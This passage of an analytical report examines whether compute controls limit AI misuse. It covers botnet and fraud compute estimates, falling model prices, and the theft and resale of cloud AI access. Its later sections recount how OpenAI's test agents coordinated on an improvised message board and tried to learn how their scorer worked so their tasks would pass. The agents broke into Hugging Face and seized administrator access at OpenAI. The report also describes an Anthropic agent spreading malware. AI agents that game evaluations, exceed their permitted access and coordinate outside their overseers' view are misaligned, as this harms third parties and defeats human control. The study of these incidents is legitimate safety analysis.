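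Puri also argues that if small models are not good enough yet, they soon will be. He collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts such models, and averaged each model's results on six tests. For each date, he took the models that had passed a given average and recorded the size that a quarter of them were smaller than. For an average of 35 percent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The preprint cites web pages as of May 2025, so the year probably ended around then.

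Epoch AI reached a similar result in August 2025 by a different method. It found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models available 6 to 12 months earlier. Both Puri and Epoch AI warn that developers may tune small models to the tests, in which case the models would be less useful than their scores suggest.

The assumption is much weaker for hacking. In the browser experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model with 27 billion parameters got less than halfway through the task even when a hundred copies tried it. Puri's result therefore applies to attacks that consist mainly of producing convincing content, not to break-ins.

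### A threshold that catches legitimate users

If ten old chips are enough for a campaign, a government could in principle lower its limits until they covered ten old chips. Puri's second finding is that this would catch a great many legitimate users. He estimated the computing that five ordinary workloads need, in units of a trillion operations (TFLOP):

| Workload | Estimated TFLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a 20-person call centre's calls for 8 hours | 10–100 |
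| Screening e-mail in a 1,000-person company for 8 hours | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects from a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1,000,000 |
| Training one system that recommends advertisements | 1,000,000–10,000,000 |

Puri concludes that the call centre and the e-mail screening each take more computing than any of the campaigns, but his figures contradict this. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. The smallest botnet in his ranges uses a model with 2 billion parameters to write 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each, which takes 10,000 TFLOP. The largest takes 600,000 TFLOP. Both totals are well above his estimates for the call centre and the e-mail screening.

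The e-mail estimate also contains an arithmetic error. Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 e-mails and 100 tokens per e-mail and gets 800,000 tokens, but the product is 10 million. With the correct total, a day of screening takes about 10,000 TFLOP, as much as the smallest botnet, and two working weeks take ten times that.

His policy conclusion, however, requires only that some legitimate uses need as much computing as a botnet, and some clearly do. A limit low enough to stop the smallest botnet would also stop a self-driving car after a few hours and prevent a laboratory from running a routine set of predictions. Suppose that 100,000 customers of cloud providers use at least as much computing as a botnet, and ten of them are running botnets. Providers that investigated all 100,000 would look into 10,000 customers for each attacker they found.

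Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that they never meant the thresholds for this purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) presents a threshold as an initial filter for the general-purpose models that most need scrutiny, and recommends other rules for risks that come from how people use a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, about 17 million times the 6 × 10¹⁷ operations needed to write the posts for the largest botnet in Puri's ranges. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud providers identify customers who train models on the scale of GPT-4, and leaves open what to do about customers who only run models.

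The reply is fair, though it means accepting the point about fraud and propaganda. These thresholds may help a government supervise the developers of powerful models, but they do nothing about someone who downloads a small model and runs it at home.

### Campaigns whose harm grows with volume

Puri acknowledges the objection that controls on computing would at least stop attackers from running larger campaigns. He accepts this for some threats, such as swarms of automated drones and mass surveillance, where more computing directly means more harm. For other threats, he replies that a modest campaign can do great damage, and gives the example of the botnet, which some people think influenced the referendum.

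The botnet, whose accounts posted about five tweets each, is a poor example. Puri's method measures what a campaign produces, not how many people read the posts or changed their vote.

Puri's method also limits his findings, because he took the size of his campaigns from historical cases. The botnet and the fraud against Ubiquiti both predate modern language models. His results therefore show that AI could repeat, with little computing, what people had already managed without it. They don't show whether the much larger campaigns that AI might make possible would run short of computing.

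Access to computing probably would not limit a much larger campaign of short posts. A botnet a thousand times larger would write at most 7,700 tokens per second. That is about 2 percent of what Epoch AI estimates one rack of GB200 chips can produce with short inputs, or 20 percent with Puri's tenfold allowance for extra work. At $8 per million tokens, the posts would cost $80,000. But for 100 million posts at five per account, the operator would also need 20 million accounts. Social media companies try to detect and delete fake accounts, so the supply of accounts would very likely limit the campaign before computing did.

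Fraud by conversation needs more hardware. An operation that writes 1,000 tokens a day to each of a million people must produce about 11,600 tokens per second, and the model has to reread each conversation before it answers. If the histories grow to 128,000 tokens, a rack produces only about 10,000 tokens per second, so the operation would need slightly more than one rack. Taking away half of its chips would halve the number of people it could talk to. The money it stole might fall by less than half if it could not have collected and laundered payments from all million people anyway.

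Computing probably becomes a limit soonest for live voice calls. Puri's estimate for voice cloning covers one reply in one call, so a fraudster who wants to make many calls at once needs more hardware. If each call took ten V100s, the most that Puri's estimate allows, a thousand simultaneous calls would take 10,000. The real number would be much lower, because the ten-chip figure includes Puri's tenfold margin and a chip can serve several calls at once. Even so, a thousand calls would require far more than a home computer, and a control that raised the price of chips would reduce the number of calls a fraudster could afford.

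### Harm that does not depend on volume

In other attacks the damage comes from a single success. The fraud against Ubiquiti was aimed at one company, and Puri models it as about ten e-mails to each of roughly 1,000 employees. If each e-mail independently has a probability p of producing a large payment, the chance that at least one of n e-mails succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each e-mail has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding, and the attacker needs only one success. With 10,000 e-mails he is almost certain to succeed. Halving his computing leaves him with 5,000 e-mails and a 99.3 percent chance, and cutting it by 90 percent still leaves him with 1,000 e-mails and a 63 percent chance. In practice the e-mails are not independent, because one suspicious employee can warn the others. Additional e-mails therefore add even less to his chance of success, so limiting his computing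 reduces that chance by less than calculated here.

Puri's simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls the corporate e-mail accounts that send the messages. Getting those accounts may well be the hardest part of the fraud, and a company can protect them even if access to chips is not restricted.

He gives a more extreme example, in which someone uses AI to help design a deadly pathogen. This might take very little computing and still cause a catastrophe. Limiting the volume of attacks would not help, since one success would be enough. But the attacker would also have to do the laboratory work, which can be limited by practical skill.

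*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and eight weeks to complete a series of practical tasks. Of these, 77 could use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

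A shortage of computing did not cause these failures. Participants could use the models freely during their sessions, and the heaviest user used only 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would cost about $11 at GPT-4.1's output price. Hong and colleagues compared token use with success on only one task, and found that people who used more tokens per session were not clearly more likely to succeed. This is weak evidence, because participants chose how much to use the models and those in difficulty may have asked more questions. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual work is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

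The trial does not rule out that AI helps in a laboratory. So few people finished that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. A better model might supply some of the missing skill, but running the same model on more chips probably would not.

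### The falling price of a fixed capability

Where computing limits an attack today, it may not for long, because the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling. Estimates of how fast vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price of matching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. Matching GPT-4 on a set of advanced science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. The fastest falls were the most recent at the time, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

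More recent data show a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 advertised prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. It found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from about 10 to 59 percent. From January to July 2026 the price did not fall. Existing models hardly became cheaper, so nearly all the savings came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

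The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI and *The Price of Progress* track the price of reaching a fixed score, which is mostly the price of the cheapest model that can reach it. Zhu averages over all models on sale. An attacker needs only the cheapest model that can do the task, so the faster estimates are closer to an attacker's situation, although they mostly cover an earlier period.

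Price per token also differs from price per completed task, since newer models may use more tokens per task. Emberson and Roodman (2026), whose work Zhu discusses, estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Zhu could not establish a decline in cost per task in his own data, but the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Emberson and Roodman's estimate.

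The speed matters because it determines how long a control can delay an attacker. Suppose that a capability is too expensive for him today, that its price falls steadily by a factor of g each year, and that a control multiplies the price he pays by m. The control then delays him by

t = ln m / ln g years.

For a control that doubles his costs, the estimates give very different delays:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Delay |
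|---|---|---|
| Zhu, per token, 2025–26 | 40 percent | 16 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, fixed benchmark score | 5 to 10 times | 4 to 5 months |
| Emberson and Roodman, per completed task | 13 times | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40 times | 2 months |

The formula assumes that prices fall steadily, but Zhu's figures for 2026 show that they can stop falling for half a year or more. A computing shortage like the one Epoch AI expects could also push prices up. Attackers who can already afford their campaigns, like all those in Puri's study, are not delayed at all.

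*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) builds the same idea into an economic model. As costs fall, more people find a dangerous capability worth acquiring, so a government has to watch more of them even if its policy stays the same. Export controls and rules for cloud access mainly affect people for whom the capability is barely worth its price. Sytsma concludes that such controls give governments a limited period, which they should use to protect the other things an attacker needs to turn a capability into harm. These may stay scarce after the models become cheap. For the campaigns in Puri's study, they would include corporate e-mail accounts, social media accounts and ways to collect money.

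## Stolen cloud accounts and resold model access

The costs calculated so far apply to attackers who pay for their own computing. Criminals also run models on other people's accounts, which security firms call LLMjacking. They steal the login to a company's cloud account, or an API key, a secret string that a program uses to prove it may use an account. The provider mistakes the thief's requests for the customer's and bills the customer. If stolen access is cheap and plentiful, neither the price of computing nor checks on customers will keep attackers from getting it.

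### How much the thieves take

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, reports the largest published bills, and Infosecurity Magazine quotes its main figures. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents and reached $1 million in total at some organisations before the thieves lost access. One thief, who supplied stolen keys to a resale service called Jet Night, made more than 500,000 model requests in less than eight hours.

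Press accounts differ on how fast the largest bill grew. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* attributes nearly $1 million in costs to those 500,000 calls, while Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports the bill and the calls separately. If both figures described the same eight hours, each call would have cost about $2. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, traced two other thefts in which the thieves made over 1.7 million successful calls. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) puts their combined cost at more than $100,000 at list prices, or roughly 6 cents a call. The Jet Night calls may have cost more because they were far longer, but the bill more likely built up over several days, since Google would hardly have chosen $100,000 as its figure for a single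 day if a victim had lost nearly $1 million in eight hours.

Wiz's two cases began with a break-in at a company that hosts other companies' AI software. Read and McCarthy's *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (2026) describes the first, and Infobae gives the figures for the second. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a separate case from May 2026, in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

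| Case | Calls attempted | Time | Average per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet Night supplier (Google) | Over 500,000 | Under 8 hours | Over 17 |
| May 2026 (CrowdStrike) | Nearly 200,000 | 2 minutes | About 1,700 |
| First stolen key (Wiz) | About 800,000 | 30 hours | 7 |
| Second stolen key (Wiz) | About 1.7 million | 13 hours | 36 |

Thefts on this scale are fairly new. According to CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate*, the security firm Sysdig warned in 2024 that a theft could cost its victim over $100,000 a day, but the peak it recorded that July was about 85,000 requests in a day. Jamie Collier of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, quoted in Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), said his team saw only a few incidents at the start of 2026 but a criminal ecosystem by November.

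### Thieves and resellers

Some groups in that ecosystem divide the labour. One breaks into companies, and another runs what Google calls "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen keys and sell access to subscribers. Google found two groups coordinating this way in one investigation, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. A fraudster or hacker can therefore buy cheap computing without knowing how to steal it.

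Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models. Help Net Security puts a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250, so the discount was 40 to 76 percent. Techzine reports discounts of 40 to 60 percent in an earlier resale campaign.

Google traced stolen keys to Jet Night. It also concludes from the low price that the service could make a profit only with stolen keys. The price is weaker evidence and does not prove this on its own, because a reseller could also save money by secretly supplying an inferior model. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that buyers face this risk.

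A month of Jet Night cost $60, less than the $85 for one full-length attempt at AISI's simulated corporate network with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison makes the service look like a better deal than it was, since "unlimited" was a criminal's advertising claim and resellers of this kind track each customer's usage. Discounted access matters mainly to someone who wants to attack thousands of targets or cannot open an account at all.

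Unit 42 attributes the growth of the resale market to the rising cost of the best models and to providers' restrictions on which countries may use them. Controls that make legitimate access more expensive or block it in a region may therefore also increase demand for stolen access. Infor.pl reports that the average price of an AI account on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026, and Collier adds that buyers pay well for company accounts but little for private ones. The average price may have risen because demand grew or because accounts became harder to keep working, but in either case stolen access is still scarce enough that sellers can charge for it.

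### Why a check on the account holder misses the user

Verifying a customer's identity tells a provider who opened an account, so it doesn't catch a thief who takes over the account later. In CrowdStrike's case, the provider required customers to describe their intended use before running models. SiliconANGLE reports that the thief submitted this form from the hijacked account, so the provider was vetting a genuine company when the thief would be the one using the models.

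Resale makes the user harder for the provider to identify. The provider sees the victim's account, and the requests arrive through the reseller's machines, which hide their origin. Unit 42 found that buyers can pay for credits anonymously, so the reseller may not know who the user is either. A stricter identity check on the victim would not identify the user.

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that stolen or misused identities played a part in 83 percent of the cloud compromises it covered, though these include many thefts unrelated to AI. Identity checks still stop attackers from opening accounts in their own names. Attackers then have to find a thief or a reseller, which adds to their trouble and perhaps their risk.

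Providers and victims can learn more from an account's activity. Sugue reports that in several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had never switched on the AI services that the thief used. Sudden large purchases of a service the company has never used are easy to notice if someone is monitoring the account.

Stolen access can also give an attacker closed models, which he could not run on his own or rented chips. The first key that Wiz traced did not work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which the thief tried first, but it did work with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three quarters of the successful calls went to Opus models. The provider still runs the model, so its safeguards against misuse should apply to the thief as they would to the customer.

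### What $100,000 of stolen access would buy

AISI's published costs allow a rough estimate of how many attacks a stolen account could support. At $85 for an attempt of 100 million tokens,

100,000 / 85 ≈ 1,180 attempts.

A theft of $100,000 in model access would pay for enough attempts at the simulated network that about 350 would succeed, if the model completed it in 3 attempts out of 10, as Claude Mythos Preview did in April. On AISI's narrow tasks, where an attempt cost about $10 on average, the same amount would pay for 10,000 attempts. A theft of $1 million would make both numbers ten times as large.

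These are upper bounds on what a thief could do with $100,000 charged to a victim, for several reasons:

- **Quotas.** The 1,180 attempts would use 118 billion tokens. To spend that in a day, the thief would have to run hundreds of agents at once, and the account's limits might not allow it.
- **Revocation.** The victim may cancel the key while the agents are still working, and the thief then has to find another key or abandon them.
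- **Price.** A stronger model may cost more than Opus 4.6. At ten times the price, $100,000 buys 118 attempts.
- **Safeguards.** Unlike AISI's testers, a thief would lose some attempts to the models' refusals.
- **Sharing.** When a reseller's customers run up the bill, no single attacker gets all of the computing.

The bound applies only to full-length attempts at this price. An attacker could make more attempts with a cheaper model, though the cheapest models AISI tested did not complete the network.

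Wiz's figures suggest that quotas need not reduce the estimate much. About 90 percent of the calls on the first stolen key succeeded, or 6.7 per second for thirty hours. If an agent makes one call every 30 seconds (an illustrative figure), that rate supports 200 agents at once. The second key, with over a million successful calls in 13 hours, could have supported about 640. Agents with long records would make larger calls than some of these, so a limit on tokens per minute would stop them sooner.

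### What limits the supply

Rate limits, which cap how much an account can use in a given time, work best against sudden bursts. In the case CrowdStrike describes, the thief sent about 1,700 requests per second, and the provider began throttling them after two minutes. In Wiz's first case, the thief averaged 7 requests per second, and the provider throttled only about 6 percent of them over thirty hours. TechRadar describes another thief who bypassed the limits entirely. An attacker running a single agent against one network would make a few calls a minute, too few to trigger a rate limit of this kind.

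Spending caps would considerably reduce the largest thefts. Unit 42 notes that many providers set no cap on token use and bill at intervals, so a victim may not learn of the theft until the bill arrives. Both Google and Unit 42 advise companies to set caps. A cap of $1,000 a day would cut a $100,000-a-day theft by 99 percent, though the thief could still make eleven attempts at AISI's network each day. A cap also fails if the thief controls an account that can change it.

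Alerts for sudden increases in spending would probably have missed the early use of two stolen keys that Wiz traced. Before the heavy use began, someone made only 14 to 120 calls a day with each key, apparently to check that it still worked. This lasted four days with the first key and seven with the second.

A victim who notices the theft can revoke the key, which hurts the resellers. Jet Night announced several outages, which Google thinks happened because victims had discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys. A customer who uses a resold model to write scam messages can wait for the service to come back. An attacker whose agent is cut off during a break-in may lose important time, but can keep the agent's record and continue with another key.

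Revoking stolen access reduces the total supply less when thieves can replace it quickly, as they could in late 2026. Infobae counts at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported security incidents between October and early November. One was Railway, which hosts other companies' applications. The intruder there obtained the stored settings of up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Many of these settings would have contained no AI key, but Railway estimates that thieves used $740,000 worth of model access with the keys they found.

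Whoever bears the loss from stolen use has a reason to prevent more of it. After the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began refunding customers, but OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, refused. Railway promised to cover what providers would not. A provider that refunds stolen use loses the revenue from it, so it has more to gain from early detection than a provider that enforces the bill.

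### How much of it serves attacks

Most of the evidence suggests that thieves resell the access they steal. Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that many of the requests in CrowdStrike's case appeared to come from a reseller's customers. Wiz thinks its second key was used by a resale group. Resellers' customers are not necessarily attackers. Unit 42 says many are software developers looking for a cheap way to use good models.

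Some buyers may be collecting a model's answers to train a copy of it, which is called distillation. Two of the companies broken into in October blamed distillation for the break-ins, and Railway also suspects it but has not established who used its customers' keys. Other thieves run up the bill only to harm the victim, which CrowdStrike calls "cost harvesting". In such cases the computing may produce nothing useful.

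There is also some direct evidence that stolen access is used in attacks. Google says that thieves used it for their own operations as well as selling it to other attackers, and TechRadar reports that some ran agents on it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a related case in which an intruder took over a company's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The first victim Wiz describes took thirty hours to cut off the thief once heavy use began, so an operation this short could have finished before anyone revoked the key.

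Attackers can also run a model directly on hijacked machines, which leaves no provider with an account to close. Techzine reports that a hacking group linked to China runs open-weight models on computers it has broken into, so that no model provider can monitor what it does.

Attackers used stolen computing in some of these cases, but the cases give no basis for estimating how often this happens. The investigators also had reasons to publish their most striking cases. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against such thefts. Google, Mandiant and Wiz all belong to one company, so their findings are less independent than those of three separate companies would be. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue that securing AI accounts would protect others from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". His statement is a forecast, whereas most of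 the use documented so far was resale.

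## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts open models. OpenAI was running the agents on its own research systems to test how well its models could hack, and they reached outside the test. Nobody had stolen the computing they used or bought it for an attack. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. It is also the main real case of many agents working together on computing that their developer supplied.

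The other detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at events from July 7 to 13. OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the damage were outside the scope, so METR's investigation does not confirm what OpenAI reports about either.

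### The course of the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. From July 7, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, many with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on July 8 some began leaving messages for each other on an internal service they shared. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

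About 700 of these agents took part in the July 11–13 attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. OpenAI reports that they went from initial access on one machine to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21.

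### What the agents were looking for

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, which they expected to find in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report also describes the agents as looking for solutions online. But METR concludes that their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because the agents had already worked out what the flags should be, so an answer key would not have helped them. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Many also had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, so details of the scorer might have helped them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, and the agents could have passed by submitting them.

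METR drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The inference about motive is therefore based partly on unreliable summaries.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, concluded that the intruding agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune. If he is right, the damage is weak evidence of what someone who wanted to cause harm could do with the same computing.

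### Who owned and paid for the computing

OpenAI supplied the computing that ran the models. Neither OpenAI nor METR has published how many chips or tokens the agents used or what these cost, and METR says OpenAI removed some quantities to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI says part of its research environment ran in a public cloud, so it probably rented some of the machines from a cloud company. Neither report names that company or discusses whether it noticed anything.

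Running 700 agents at once would take roughly 175 to 280 chips, based on the figures in the first section. Wang and colleagues ran about 2.5 agents per chip, and Epoch AI's figures for a large open model with long inputs imply about four. The size of OpenAI's main model is not public, and it may need more chips per agent. But even five times as many chips would be far fewer than the tens of thousands needed for a training run on the scale of GPT-4.

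The cost may also have been modest. Suppose each of the 700 agents used 100 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's tests on its simulated corporate network. The total would be 70 billion tokens, or about $60,000 at the price of Claude Opus 4.6. The largest thefts of model access described in the previous section would have provided access worth that much in a day.

Both estimates leave out the tens of thousands of agents that never joined the message board. A deliberate attacker would not need those extra agents, because he could connect his agents from the start, but he would need a comparable model. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

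The agents also used other people's computers. They used a machine that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, as a staging post, and they used some of Hugging Face's own machines. Neither report states who paid for this use. The agents ran commands and stored data on these machines, but neither report describes the models copying themselves there and running on them. The attack therefore depended on OpenAI's computing throughout.

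Investigating the attack also took a lot of computing. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access in six days, more than six times the illustrative cost of the attack. OpenAI provided this access free. A victim without such support would have needed far longer to work out what hundreds of agents had done.

### What the number of agents added

Nobody has repeated the attack with a smaller group, so no measurement exists of how much the number mattered. The most plausible benefit is that more agents made it likelier that one of them would find something the rest could use. One agent found the first way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another shared a working copy of the method. As an illustration, if each agent had an independent 1 in 500 chance of making such a discovery, a single agent would probably fail, but a group of 700 would have a 75 percent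 chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 1/500)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.75

After the discovery, a large group could also divide the work. METR describes agents specialising in separate parts of the attack while a few others assigned tasks. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent took part.

OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more computing for reasoning, and some had computing budgets far beyond those in its public products. Agents were also more likely to use the board when their tasks were difficult. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with a large budget and a task it could not solve had plenty of time to look for another way to pass. OpenAI could have reduced this risk with smaller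 budgets, but then it would have learned less about what its models could do.

Using many agents also caused problems. Agents duplicated each other's work and sometimes overwrote it. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another accidentally posted under the wrong name and triggered an unintended action. Wang and colleagues saw a similar limit in their experiment, where a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64.

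METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents looked for a general way to fool the scorer but did not find one during the period METR studied. The 700 agents did serious damage to Hugging Face, but fewer might have been enough.

A large group is also easier to notice. Heavy use by earlier agents had made the shared internal service fail on July 4, which led OpenAI to open a security investigation. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden might therefore prefer a smaller group, even with enough computing power to run a larger one.

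### What the message board added

There is better evidence that the shared channel mattered. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some of these involved experiments that could ruin an agent's own task, which agents near the end of their budgets ran, leaving the results for others. Some agents' programs sent information to the board after the agents had finished.

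The board also let work continue after an agent's budget ran out. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. A token limit on each agent therefore does not limit the whole group in the same way, because the next agent can start from what the last one learned.

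The agents used the board mostly to share what they knew. METR counted about 37,000 messages from July 7 to 13 that offered information or ideas, 19,000 that asked questions or made requests, and fewer than 4,000 that dealt mainly with coordination. News spread quickly through these messages. Once an agent confirmed the first way into Hugging Face's data, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within the day.

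METR warns that its AI analysts may have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. It also notes that judging the difficulty of some milestones would take more experiments or closer study. But the value of the experiments that ended an agent's own run does not depend on how difficult the milestones were, because a lone agent could not have used the results.

The agents' communication channel needed almost no computing, since they stored short texts on a service that was already running, so controls on chips could not have removed it. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on July 6, it erased an earlier message board, but agents in the new tests were communicating again within about 20 hours of starting.

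Some of the group's results also outlasted the agents. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service.

### Who was able to stop the agents

OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time, but for several weeks it did not recognise how serious the activity was. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems.

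| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about an earlier test, and OpenAI's on-call staff decide that they need not stop it |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI takes the affected service offline, makes repairs and restarts its tests |
| July 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, for an unknown reason |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI stops the tests and blocks new ones |
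| July 23 | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with the main model's family |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

The June 27 decision was the clearest missed opportunity, because responders had already connected the alert to ExploitGym and to agents using a shared service as a message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access as early as late May. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the communication between agents in early July.

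Activity during the attack fell most sharply at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped together, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, since they had not discussed running out of budget at the same time. Neither report attributes the stop to a decision by anyone at OpenAI. If these agents had not stopped, Hugging Face might have faced a much larger group when it closed its systems the next day.

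Hugging Face also had Modal lock the agents out of the rented machine. This ended their access to Hugging Face, but agents continued to work on OpenAI's own systems. By July 19 they had administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which put the company's control over its own machines at risk. An alert came at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. This was eight days after an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

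A cloud company that owned some of the hardware could presumably also have switched it off, but it would have had to know what its customer's agents were doing. Neither report mentions any attempt to get a cloud company to switch off hardware.

### Why checks on customers could not have applied

The agents had not bought chips, rented machines or paid for a model account, so no seller had a chance to check them. If a cloud company had verified its customer, it would have found OpenAI, a well-known company with a lawful reason to run the tests. Modal's customer was also legitimately renting the machine that the agents took over. Better identity checks would have confirmed who both customers were without revealing the attack.

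Safeguards that examine what a model does, rather than who is using it, could have applied to this attack. OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although testing this was outside its scope.

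OpenAI also reports preliminary experiments in which the models ran with the tools and instructions from one of its public products. Their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 percent of its previous level under this setup. OpenAI ran the tests itself after the attack, and nobody independent has confirmed the result. It suggests that outside customers were using these models under tighter control than OpenAI's researchers were.

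In a comparable case at Anthropic, an agent running the company's Claude Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package during an evaluation. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the agent used credentials it obtained this way to enter a security company's infrastructure. The 15 systems belonged to other people, but the attack again came from a test of a model, not from someone who had bought access to carry it out. SC Media does not report who supplied the computing for the model itself.

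### Halting runs as a response

The owner of the machines has options that no outside seller of computing has. It can stop a run, block access to the model, cut network connections, close a channel between agents or reduce the agents' budgets. All of these depend on someone noticing the problem and on someone having the authority to act.

Under OpenAI's new rules, a system that monitors the models' written reasoning alerts staff, with a target of 30 minutes after it detects something worrying. If the staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. It claims that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An alert alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI received one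 on June 27 and let the test continue.

In September, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models after another research model gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as OpenAI's second pause in three months. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

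It is less clear how quickly OpenAI acted. The 11-day pause ended on October 1, so it must have started on September 20, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the internet access to September 2. If that date is right, OpenAI waited 18 days before the pause, but the date may be a misprint for September 20.

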